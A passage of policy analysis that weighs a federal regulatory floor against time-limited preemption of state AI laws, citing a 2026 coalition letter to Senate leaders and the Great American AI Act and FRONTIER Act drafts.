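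A federal floor would provide some of these benefits without preempting state laws. It would give every developer the same basic definitions, and states could add to them. On September 16, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for this arrangement, along with mandatory independent audits. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The drawback for companies is that they would still have to follow the rules of the strictest state, which is probably California at the moment.

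A time limit on overriding state laws would be a compromise. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, has no end date. A three-year limit would require Congress to show that its standard had kept up or let the states resume. If there were no limit, a developer content with the federal rules could oppose every change to them.
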